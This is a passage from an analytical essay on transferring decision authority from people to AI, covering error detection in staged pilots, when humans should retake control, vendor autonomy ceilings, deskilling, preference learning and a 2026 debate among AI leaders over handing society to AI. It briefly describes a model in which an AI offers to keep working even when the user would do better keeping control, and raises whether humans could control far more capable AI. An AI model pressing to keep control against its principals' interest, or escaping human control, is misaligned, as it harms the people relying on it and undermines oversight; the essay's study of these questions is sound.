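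Requiring no serious adverse events is a much weaker test. Suppose acne treatment seriously harms one patient in 100,000, and the AI's mistakes raise that to one in 10,000. The AI would still have a 95% chance of treating 500 patients without a serious event.

These limits also hold only if the cases are alike. If only 10 of a lender's 100 trial applications came from farms, a clean record is consistent with an error rate of up to 26% on farms. An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, may handle this better. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, so a clean record would put the upper limit on the error rate at 1.2% for each class. However, Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the threshold as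 250 patients in total, for a system that covers 192 drugs. If so, a clean record would be very weak evidence about the rarer drugs. A new version of the AI is also a different case, so strictly the count should start again with each update.

Someone also has to notice the errors. If physicians catch only half of them, 100 cases in a row with no detected errors are consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%, instead of 3%. For a lender, the delay in finding errors matters more. The lender can check ownership within days, but a default may take two years, and by then the vendor will have replaced the model.

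Checking a sample takes little reviewing time but is slow to reveal a change. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would contain 100, so a month with no errors in the sample would provide no more evidence than the approval stage did. If the AI then began to make errors in 1% of prescriptions, or ten a month, the sample would miss all ten in about one month out of three.

Doctronic's experience suggests that real transfers can take longer than planned. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that physicians were still authorising every request after about three months. The office had heard of no serious safety incidents. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and physicians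 agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That would fall short of Nolla's 95%, but the sample was small, disagreement doesn't show which side was wrong, and two physicians might not agree with each other 95% of the time either.

### When a person should take back control

A staged plan usually moves authority in one direction, but an AI's reliability can get worse. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model an AI agent whose errors cluster because each mistake corrupts the information it uses next. In their example, a coding agent looks for a file in the wrong place, then wrongly reports that part of the setup is missing.

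In the model, each error adds to a baseline error rate, and that addition fades with time. A supervisor decides when to take over, how carefully to check while in control, and when to hand control back, with a cost for each handover.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how this can save money. An AI agent works through a queue of files for a lender. Its baseline error rate is 1%, and each error adds four percentage points to that rate. That increase halves every ten files. An error costs $1,000. An officer who takes over costs $20 per file and makes no errors, so he should be in control whenever the AI's error rate would be above 2%. After an isolated error, the rate jumps to 5% and takes 20 files to fall back to 2%.

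| Arrangement | Average cost per file |
|---|---|
| AI always in control | About $25 |
| Officer always in control | $20 |
| Officer takes over after each error until the rate falls to 2% | About $13 |

The saving depends on noticing errors quickly. If the lender discovers an isolated error only after 20 more files, the extra risk has already faded, so taking over does little good. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees each error in time, and they note that delays may make steady supervision more valuable.

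In the simulations, the best policy found depended heavily on how strongly errors led to further errors. When the AI started in control, the human was in charge 46% of the time under the baseline assumptions. This fell to 0.9% when the effect of past errors was half as strong and rose to 74% when it was one and a half times as strong. Raising the human's fixed cost from 75% to 125% of the baseline reduced the human's share of the time from 76% to 14%. When handovers cost more, whichever side started in control tended to keep it, so a lender that finds handovers expensive should choose more carefully who starts.

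There is some evidence that errors cluster. In records of coding agents and other multi-step tasks, Yan and colleagues predicted errors better when they accounted for earlier ones. The coding test was small, with 52 errors in 78 sessions. It also doesn't confirm the model's assumption that human checking breaks the chain of errors. The approach suits an agent that spends hours on one loan file better than it suits separate loan applications, whose errors may be unrelated unless they share a cause such as a faulty update.

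### Ceilings that the vendor sets

The lender may not be free to choose how much authority to transfer, because the vendor also limits what its product can do alone. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) models a vendor that sells several versions of an AI product. Each version has a price, a ceiling on how much of the work the AI may do, and a set of tools for directing and supervising it. Some customers would gain more than others by delegating, but the vendor can't tell which.

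Under the model's main assumptions, customers who gain more from delegation buy versions with both higher ceilings and better supervisory tools, because someone who delegates more work also gains more from having the AI do it accurately. The correlation between ceilings and supervisory tools was 0.90 among 14 general commercial products that Caro-Burnett scored with ChatGPT's help in May 2026.

A vendor may set a low ceiling even when the AI could safely do more. Suppose a small lender would gain $60,000 a year if the AI did all of a task, and a large lender would gain $100,000. Each lender's gain is proportional to the share of the task the AI does, and serving each lender costs the vendor $20,000 times the square of that share.

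| What the vendor offers | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy for $60,000, which both buy | $80,000 |
| Full autonomy for $100,000, which only the large lender buys | $80,000 |
| Half autonomy for $30,000 and full autonomy for $80,000 | $85,000 |

The vendor does best by capping the autonomy of the cheap version, because the large lender would buy that version too if it could do everything. The cap has nothing to do with safety, and it reduces the combined gains of the vendor and the two lenders by $15,000 compared with selling full autonomy to both.

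A high ceiling doesn't prove safety either. In Caro-Burnett's model, the AI offers to continue whenever delegation has positive value, even if the user would gain more by keeping control. If an officer would earn the lender $100 on a task and the AI would earn it $80, the AI still offers to do the task. A lender should therefore set its own limit based on its own tests, below the vendor's ceiling if necessary.

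### What people lose when they stop deciding

Taking back control works only if the person can still do the job. In the example with the queue of files, suppose the officer has lost enough skill that he now prevents only half of the AI's errors. He should then take over only when the AI's error rate is above 4%. After an isolated error, the rate stays above that level for about four files. The lender still has the right to take over but benefits much less from using it.

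A study of colonoscopies suggests that such losses can appear quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced an AI for spotting polyps. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

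This was an observational study, so changes in workload or patients may explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which might be easier to reverse.

Whether such a loss matters depends on how often people have to work without the AI. Suppose the AI raises detection by 4 points when it is on, and detection falls by 6 points when it is off. The hospital finds more adenomas overall only if the AI is on in more than 60% of examinations. A hospital that uses the AI in half of its examinations would do worse than one that never bought it. A transfer of authority that stops halfway can therefore be worse than either completing it or never starting.

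People may also never acquire the skill. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who chooses in each period between a quick project with an immediate payoff and a longer one with a larger, later payoff. An unskilled researcher succeeds more often with AI but becomes skilled only by working without it. Passing up a quick payoff also takes self-control, and the effort this requires rises with the square of the payoff forgone.

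Suppose an unskilled researcher succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% with AI. A successful quick project is worth 1, a successful long project is worth 1.4 in today's terms, and the weight on self-control is 0.6. Without AI, the long project is worth 0.4 × 1.4 − 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.46 to her and the quick one is worth 0.40, so she chooses the long one and becomes skilled.

Once AI is available, the quick payoff she has to resist doubles to 0.80. If she discounts the future heavily, she does quick projects with AI and never learns, which Fudenberg and Levine call discouragement. If she is patient, she still works alone, but the long project is now worth only 0.18 to her and the quick one 0.30, so she switches to the quick one. They call this reversal, and it leaves her worse off even though she never uses AI.

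AI can also have the opposite effect. Skilled people face bigger temptations because they could earn more right away, so in the model some researchers stay unskilled to avoid those temptations. AI brings a similar temptation to the unskilled, so a patient researcher may no longer have a reason to stay unskilled.

The model is theoretical and assumes AI does either the whole task or none of it. Fudenberg and Levine cite experiments that fit parts of it. In one, software engineers with AI help learned less and did not work much faster, and those who delegated everything learned the least. In another, students who had practised with unrestricted AI did worse on a later exam without it. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

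### When everyone's knowledge runs down

Each loan officer's investigations also teach his colleagues something about local firms. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI advice makes people investigate less. In the model, a good decision needs both shared general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. Human effort produces both, but people ignore the benefit to others when choosing how much effort to make. AI agents give advice about the particular case, so people make less effort and add less to the shared knowledge. If the advice is accurate enough and people's effort responds to it strongly enough, the shared knowledge eventually disappears.

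A much simpler calculation shows how such a threshold can arise. Let k be a lender's shared knowledge of its market, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose a fifth of it goes out of date each year. Officers add 0.5 × s × k × (1 − k) a year, where s is the share of their former investigating that they still do. Existing knowledge helps them find more, but there is less left to find as k rises. Over time, k settles at 1 − 0.4/s.

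| Share of investigating that officers still do (s) | Shared knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 40% or less | 0 |

Acemoglu and colleagues find that society can be better off with moderately accurate AI advice than with very accurate advice, and that better ways of pooling what people learn always help. A lender could apply the second finding by keeping a shared record of what loan officers learn on visits. The collapse of general knowledge depends on people being its source, so an AI that could investigate a new market by itself would weaken the argument.

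Employers may speed up the loss of human skill by hiring fewer beginners. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) cites payroll data showing a relative fall of about 16% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers' employment held steady. It argues that today's gains from AI rely on experts who trained before AI, and that no single firm can fix the shortage of experts that will follow. A lender that trains juniors to do the work by hand pays for the training alone and may lose them to a rival.

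### Keeping the skill and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to reserve some cases for people. Suppose an AI is right about ownership 95% of the time and an officer who stays in practice is right 92% of the time. A wrong answer costs $500, and the officer's time costs $20 per file. The table compares three ways to give the lender's officers 200 files of practice a year.

| Remedy | Yearly cost | Main weakness |
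|---|---|---|
| The officer decides without AI | $7,000 | Clients bear the extra errors |
| The officer answers first, but the AI's answer stands | $4,000 | He may not try hard, because his answer changes nothing |
| The officer practises on old files with known answers | $4,000 | He doesn't meet clients or visit workshops |

Suppose the AI might be unavailable for 500 files, and practice would keep the officers at 92% rather than let them fall to 82%. Practice would save $25,000 during the outage. If all three remedies preserve skill equally well, reserving live cases is worth its cost of $7,000 a year when the chance of such an outage is above 28% a year, and the other two are worth their cost when it is above 16%. There is little evidence on whether the remedies work equally well, or on how much practice an officer needs.

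If the lender picks the reserved cases at random, they also show how well people now decide without the AI, which the lender needs to know before it moves more authority in either direction. Reserving only the cases where officers nearly match the AI would cost less, but those cases may give officers poor practice for the unusual files on which the lender would most need them.

The lender could also have only a few officers keep practicing. This costs less, but it leaves fewer places for beginners to learn. Beginners could still use an AI that gives only hints and feedback, which in the experiment with students avoided most of the harm caused by unrestricted access. Brookings doubts that people will choose such tools themselves, because students who want an answer will switch to a system that gives them one. An employer, however, can decide which version its trainees use.

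Some skills aren't worth keeping. If the AI that handles a lender's small renewals fails, clients can usually wait a day or two, or the lender can use another vendor's AI, provided the two don't fail for the same reason. A hospital has more reason to keep its staff's skills, because a patient in the middle of an examination can't wait for the software to be fixed.

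## Whether judgment will stay with humans as AI learns preferences

Practice keeps a loan officer able to judge, but the lender needs his judgment only as long as AI can't supply it. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that it couldn't in their 2018 model of hidden opportunities and hidden costs. They called judgment "uniquely human" at the time because no machine could work out what each action was worth in each situation. But they ended the paper by doubting that this would last. When a person overrules a machine because of a hidden cost, the decision becomes data, and with enough of this data the machine may be able to predict the person's next decision.

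### How judgment becomes prediction

The 2018 paper treats judgment as whatever people can't describe, since a machine could in principle use anything they could describe. But an AI can infer preferences from choices without a description. Suppose a credit manager lends to nearly every firm with a default risk below 15% and refuses nearly every firm above it. She may never have said how she weighs a default against a lost client, but her choices imply that she considers a default about 5.7 times as bad (0.85 / 0.15). An AI can apply that ratio to new applications.

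Developers of language models use a more general version of this method. People pick the better of two answers to the same request, and a scoring model learns to predict their choices. Suppose people prefer loan memo A to memo B 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and prefer B to C at the same odds. The usual formula multiplies the odds, so it predicts that people will prefer A to C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well.

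Language models also learn a good deal about people's values from ordinary writing, and they can follow instructions. If the credit manager tells an AI agent that the lender wants to support family firms through one bad year, the agent can apply that goal to a case she never mentioned.

A person's choices can mislead an AI when they rest on information the AI lacks. Suppose the AI puts a firm's default risk at 8%, but the officer saw idle machines during a visit, puts the risk at 20% and refuses the loan. Without information about the visit, the AI would infer that he considers a default at least 11.5 times as bad as a lost client (0.92 / 0.08), when he uses a ratio of nine. It would then refuse too many sound firms. The lender can avoid this by recording the officer's estimate of the risk separately from his decision.

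The predictions an AI shows people also affect what it can learn from them. In the 2018 model, officers who see a good prediction act only on hidden costs, so a lender that always shows the prediction will collect many examples of hidden costs and hardly any of hidden opportunities. Agrawal and colleagues suggest withholding some predictions so that the machine can learn from examples of both.

Their companion paper, *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (2018), treats judgment as something people gain from experience. This makes it easier to see how a machine could acquire judgment, because a lender's experience is largely in its loan records. Experience can also make prediction unnecessary. If the lender learns that full loans are profitable whether firms repay early or late, it no longer needs to predict when they will repay.

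### Which limits still hold

Agrawal and colleagues named three obstacles to this process in 2018: rare events, privacy and workers who don't want to train their replacement.

Rare events give an AI too few examples to learn from. Suppose the lender gets about two applications a year from a certain kind of firm, out of 2,000 in total. An AI that relied only on the credit manager's decisions about such firms would need about 96 of them, or 48 years' worth, to estimate her approval rate to within ten percentage points. Current models depend less on such counts because they can draw on information about similar firms elsewhere and can learn more from one written explanation than from a yes or no. The limit still holds for values peculiar to the lender, such as how much profit its owners would give up to keep a town's last factory open. The credit manager may not know that either, but she can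 ask the owners.

Privacy still keeps an AI from learning some facts. A client might tell a loan officer about a divorce but not want it on file. However, the divorce mainly affects the chance of default, so knowing about it gives the officer private information, not better judgment. If the client hides it from everyone, the officer has no advantage. Privacy does less to keep an AI from learning how the lender weighs a default against a lost client, because that isn't private information about a client.

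Some forms of sabotage work better than others. If an officer reverses a random 20% of his decisions to spoil the training data, firms he would normally approve 90% of the time get approval 74% of the time, and firms he would normally approve 10% of the time get it 26% of the time. The AI can still tell the two groups apart, though it needs about 2.8 times as many examples. An officer who refused every farm would do more damage, because the AI would learn a false rule. He could also stop writing down his reasons, which is harder to detect. This limit probably still matters for what only a lender's own staff know. It matters less for common preferences, which an AI can learn from other people.

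Since 2018, it has also become harder for AI to learn human preferences from people's decisions, because people now make many of them with an AI's advice. In Anthropic's trial of experts' judgment calls, the AI agent determined about 72% of the choices. A new AI trained on such choices would mostly learn the previous AI's preferences. The cases a lender reserves to keep its officers in practice would be better training examples, provided the officers decide them without AI.

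The 2018 limits all remain, but each now protects a narrower range of human judgment. They also protect private information more than judgment in the strict sense.

### If AI judges better but is scarce

Even if AI became better than people at every decision, people might keep some because of comparative advantage. This argument depends on AI capacity being limited, so that using AI on one case means not using it on another.

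Suppose a lender receives 100 large applications and 100 renewals a day. Its AI can study 100 cases a day in depth, and so can its officers. The table shows how much the lender gains from each case they study.

| | Large loan | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $1,000 | $200 |
| Officers | $400 | $180 |

The AI is better than the officers at both large loans and renewals. The lender gains $118,000 a day if the AI takes the large loans and the officers take the renewals, but $60,000 if they swap. The officers should decide the renewals because using a person instead of the AI loses the lender only $20 on a renewal, compared with $600 on a large loan.

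This argument should do little to reassure anyone who wants people to keep the important decisions, because in this example they keep the least important ones. It also stops working when AI capacity becomes plentiful. If the AI could study 200 cases a day, it would earn $120,000 alone, and the officers would keep the renewals only if the AI cost at least $20 more per case than they did.

### Who gets the unfamiliar questions

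Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, ask how a manager should distribute questions once AI can produce new knowledge. Their model starts from one question with a known answer, which is less helpful for questions further away from it. At the lender, the known case might be a loan to a bakery, and the most distant case a loan to a firm whose product nobody has sold before.

Routine workers extrapolate from what is known, so their answers lose value steadily with distance until they are worth nothing. Specialists, whom the paper calls geniuses, can answer any question, but the cost rises with the square of the distance. An AI works like a specialist. The value of an answer at distance d is

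- 1 − d/m for a routine worker, who can't help beyond distance m;
- 1 − cd² for a specialist or an AI, where a higher c means less efficient work.

In this example, m is 0.4 and c is 2 for the human specialist. The last two columns show an AI that is less efficient than the specialist (c = 3) and one that is more efficient (c = 1).

| Distance | Routine worker | Human specialist | Less efficient AI | More efficient AI |
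|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI is never more efficient than human specialists but is in unlimited supply. The specialists should then take the most distant questions, where their lead over the AI is largest. In the short run, routine workers keep their existing questions and the AI takes the rest. In the long run, the AI also replaces routine workers wherever its answers are better.

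The model implies that routine workers can disappear even if AI is much less efficient than human specialists, although the abstract suggests that this happens only if AI comes close to their efficiency. The AI beats routine workers on every question if its c is at most 1/m², which is 6.25 here, more than three times the specialist's figure. Any AI that could answer even the most distant question without a loss would meet this condition.

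The human role at the frontier depends entirely on the assumption about efficiency. Suppose the AI is more efficient in the last column. If its supply is unlimited, specialists have nothing left to do. If its supply is limited, the paper's conclusion is reversed, and the AI should take the most distant questions, where its lead is largest, while people take the familiar ones.

That assumption is already doubtful in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct the day after its release. Alpöge guided Claude through the proof but wrote that it then "began to leave me in awe", as Giella reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*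 (2026). But no such check exists for whether a lender should want to finance a new kind of firm.

### Spotting opportunities and valuing results

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal and colleagues divide judgment into two abilities. Opportunity judgment is recognising a chance to start or improve something. Payoff judgment is knowing which action to take in a given situation. They separate both from implementation, the work of carrying out an improvement.

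In their model, a person improves a piece of work in rounds and stops when he sees nothing more to improve. An officer with an 80% chance of spotting another improvement each time makes four improvements on average, and one with a 90% chance makes nine. If an AI tool adds $100 to the net value of each improvement, the first officer gains $400 and the second gains $900. Better tools therefore always make opportunity judgment more valuable. They make payoff judgment more valuable only if they raise the chance that an improvement works, which may not happen if people respond to the tool by putting in less effort.

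The evidence that judgment will stay with humans is weaker than it once seemed. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, relied partly on a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers. The study reported that AI raised the output of top scientists by 81% because they were better at judging its suggestions. MIT reviewed the study and said it wanted it withdrawn from public discourse (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025), so it is not reliable evidence.

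Agrawal and colleagues cite a better source, an experiment by Roldán-Monés (2024) in a university debating competition. Access to an AI tool made weaker debaters clearer and stronger debaters more credible and better at refutation. Agrawal and colleagues interpret clarity as implementation and the other qualities as judgment, but the experiment didn't measure implementation and judgment separately.

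They also use the model to ask when AI should do the whole job. They argue that an automated system needs its judgment fixed in advance, so it will miss some opportunities that a person would notice. Missing one opportunity can mean missing others, because each improvement can lead to another. Suppose an officer redesigns the lender's standard loans with an AI tool. The figures below are invented, and each automated version is slightly worse than the officer at both kinds of judgment but costs much less to run.

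| Arrangement | Chance of spotting another improvement | Net gain per improvement | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer with an AI tool | 80% | $420 | $1,680 |
| AI alone | 72% | $709 | $1,823 |
| Officer with a better AI tool | 80% | $520 | $2,080 |
| AI alone, with better judgment | 76% | $750 | $2,375 |

In the second row, the AI is only 10% less likely than the officer to spot each improvement, but it makes 36% fewer of them because missed opportunities add up. The AI is still the better choice at first because it is cheap. A better tool then saves the officer $100 of work per improvement, which makes him the better choice again. Agrawal and colleagues call this a paradox because progress in AI has made automation less attractive.

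The paradox disappears in the last row, where the same progress also improves the automated system's judgment. The paper's model holds that judgment fixed while the tool gets better. That assumption was more realistic for software that followed set rules than for today's agents, which can change their plans mid-task. Whether better AI favours leaving decisions to people therefore depends on whether it improves faster as a tool than it does at making judgments.

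The paper's results on teams concern who should carry out improvements when one person is better at spotting them and another is better at valuing them. Suppose the loan officer has the ideas and the credit manager knows what they are worth. If the manager drafts the new loans, the officer has to tell her about every idea, but if he drafts them, he consults her only about the drafts that work. When a conversation costs $50 and half the drafts work, conversations cost an average of $50 per idea if she does the drafting and $25 if he does.

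Agrawal and colleagues point out that he will also put less effort into each draft, because every success means another conversation, and they treat this as a drawback of giving him control. But in their model, he could work as hard as she would and still need fewer conversations, so he should always be in charge of drafting if the two are equally good at it. His advantage shrinks as AI improves. Once 90% of drafts work, his advantage is worth only $5 per idea, and a small difference in skill can outweigh it.

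The paper considers only people, but the same reasoning might apply if an AI had the ideas. The AI would draft the changes and ask the credit manager only about those that worked. She would still decide what they were worth, but each answer would teach the AI more about how she decides.

### How well AI does without an answer key

The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI took over implementation before judgment but is now improving at both. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Writing code is mostly implementation. The company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This figure is better evidence of opportunity judgment, because leading a project involves noticing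 what to try next.

The estimate has weaknesses. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work. An AI can also "lead" a project after people have chosen the question and decided what a good result would be worth. But inflated ratings could explain the whole increase only if they had become far more inflated within six months.

METR's findings are mixed. Kinniment and colleagues found models improving even on tasks that are hard to score, but METR's staff thought none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations were useful. Designing an evaluation requires seeing what is worth measuring, which is close to what Agrawal and colleagues call opportunity judgment. One organisation's opinion of one kind of task can't establish a general limit, and a newer model might do better.

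Better judgment is also harder to define without an answer key. If two experienced credit managers disagree about how much a lost client matters, an AI that follows one manager's view hasn't made a mistake. A lender can test whether an AI predicts its credit manager's decisions, but it has no similar test of whether her preferences are right.

### Whose preferences the decision serves

People might therefore have a claim to the final say even if AI judges better than they do. If a decision is supposed to serve someone's preferences, that person arguably has the right to make it.

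This claim is compatible with AI deciding individual cases. Suppose tiredness or haste makes the credit manager depart from her settled view on a random 5% of files. Shown the same file twice, she would give the same answer about 90% of the time. An AI that had learned her settled view would match her answers 95% of the time, so it would be a better guide to what she wants than her own decision when she is tired or rushed. But if she concluded after a recession that the lender should do more for farms, the AI would have no grounds for treating her change of mind as an error, because its record of her decisions would be out of date.

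The claim also belongs to the principal, not to every human in the process. The loan officer decides on the lender's behalf, so his own preferences give him no right to approve a loan. The lender's owners can set its aims, within the law, and can take authority back from an officer or an AI that doesn't follow them. This is a reason for humans to keep the right to set and change the trade-offs, but not a reason to require a human signature on every loan.

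Setting the aims gives the owners little control if they can't tell whether the AI is following them. They would have formal authority over the lender's aims, but the AI would have real authority. Checking the AI's decisions on a random sample of loans against the stated trade-offs would help, as long as someone at the lender could still understand its reasons.

A society has no single owner whose preferences determine which outcomes to pursue. Its members disagree about how much different outcomes are worth, so they also need a decision process they accept as legitimate.

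### The November 2026 dispute

AI company leaders argued publicly about this in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that, according to her sources, many people at Anthropic believe humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less or not at all once the evidence shows that the cars are safer than human drivers.

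Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps in a way "derived from human values". He had also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

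Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that handing governance to AI would be "a terrible idea", according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). He called his view of AI completing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, "mixed". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more AI agency was "clearly desirable in many cases" of that kind. But he accepted that society might need to slow some uses to protect jobs or to limit AI that builds more powerful AI. The Straits Times noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

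Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) considers how people could keep control of their institutions. The essay gives Ball's own views, not those of his employer, OpenAI. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in the lecture behind the essay that many in the industry expect AI to take over because they share "the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good.

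Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with him against the slogans. Williams (2026) doubted Amodei, arguing in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thought that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and that every alternative he knew of was at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

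The executives' stated positions on governance are closer than the argument suggests. Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they oppose handing society over to AI. But each runs or helps to run a company that sells increasingly autonomous AI and gains from looking more trustworthy than its competitors. The actions their products let AI take without permission are better evidence of how much authority they would give it.

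The example of self-driving cars supports delegating some decisions but not others. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, and the passenger still chooses the destination, so the main question is whether the car or the person drives more safely. Distributing an economy's resources is different because people disagree about who should get what. That disagreement would remain even if an AI could perfectly predict the effects of every policy. Amodei gave this kind of reason when he wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security.

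Wang raised the harder question of whether people could keep control even if everyone agreed they should. He found it hard to imagine humanity controlling an AI a thousand times more capable in every field. If he is right, a law reserving decisions for people would protect their formal authority, but the AI could still determine what they decided.
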